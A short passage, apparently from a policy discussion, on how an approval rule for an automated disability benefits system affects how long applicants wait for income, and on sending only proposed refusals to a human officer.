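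New applicants go without payments while they wait for a decision. A rule that required an officer to approve every claim could leave a disabled person without income for months, even when the system had correctly found the claim valid. The rule could avoid this by letting the system grant clear claims and sending every proposed refusal to an officer, though applicants facing refusal would still wait without income unless the agency made interim payments.
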